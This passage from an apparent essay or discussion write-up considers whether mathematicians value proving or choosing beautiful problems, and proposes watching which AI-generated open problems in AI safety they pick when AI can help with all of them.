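The experiment also tests only the pleasure of proving. Another mathematician in the same discussion said that much of the joy of mathematics comes from seeing mathematical objects for the first time and inventing the language to describe them. A theorist like that could hand every proof to a machine without regret and still choose problems for their beauty. One could test for this by watching which problems people pick when AI can help with all of them. A third participant had just published more than 100 pages of AI-generated open problems in AI safety for mathematicians. Outsiders could rate those problems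 for beauty, and safety researchers could rate them for usefulness. The problems mathematicians chose over the next year would then show which quality they care about more.
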